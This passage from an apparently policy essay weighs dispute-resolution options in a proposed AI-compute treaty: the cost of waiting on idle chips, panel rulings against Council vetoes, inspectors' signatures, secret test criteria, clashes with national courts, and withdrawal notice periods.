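If each chip rents for $2.50 an hour (another invented figure), 1,000 idle chips cost $60,000 a day. Waiting for the panel would cost the company $540,000, and waiting for the ombudsperson about $1.6 million. The state complaint would cost $2.4 million and leave the company without a model. Lionel Dumont's petition to the UN Ombudsperson took almost 14 months. At that pace, the idle chips would cost about $25 million, although the company would surely have rented them to somebody else before then.

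If the panel instead agreed with the inspector on day 8, the company could replace the disputed method with one on the list and apply again. It might do this on day 1 instead of appealing. But it can only do so if the inspector says which method is the problem, and the MIRI draft does not require that. Requiring inspectors to give specific reasons might therefore save more time than any of the three forums.

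### Combinations that conflict

A panel's rulings cannot bind the body if any Council member can veto them. The treaty could exempt rulings on questions of fact from the veto, or let the Council overturn a ruling only by consensus and with published reasons. Under the second rule, a two-member Council of the United States and China could still overturn any ruling they both disliked.

Because inspectors can refuse a run by withholding a signature, the treaty would need a clause under which a ruling replaces the missing signature, as the timetable requires. It should also make inspectors raise all their objections at once. Otherwise an inspector who lost an appeal over a training method could refuse the same run because of its data.

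Secret criteria are also unfair when the developer bears the burden of proof, since nobody can show that they pass a test they have not seen. If publishing a test would help developers cheat, the body should have to prove that the developer failed it. Eight days may be enough to compare two training methods, but not to decide from scratch what a new kind of model could do. A treaty that provided for full merits review of such predictions would have to allow more time.

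National courts could contradict a binding panel. For example, a Spanish court could cancel the measure that enforces a pause after the panel has upheld the pause. The treaty could require companies to go to the panel first, and it could call for national judges to accept the panel's findings of fact, but it cannot guarantee that every constitutional court will do so.

Easy withdrawal would weaken binding review as well. Finke recommends four months' notice, so that members could respond if a state outside the agreement started building a data centre big enough to catch up with them. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice. A government might accept a binding panel more readily if it could leave in four months, but it could also leave before a slow tribunal ruled against it.
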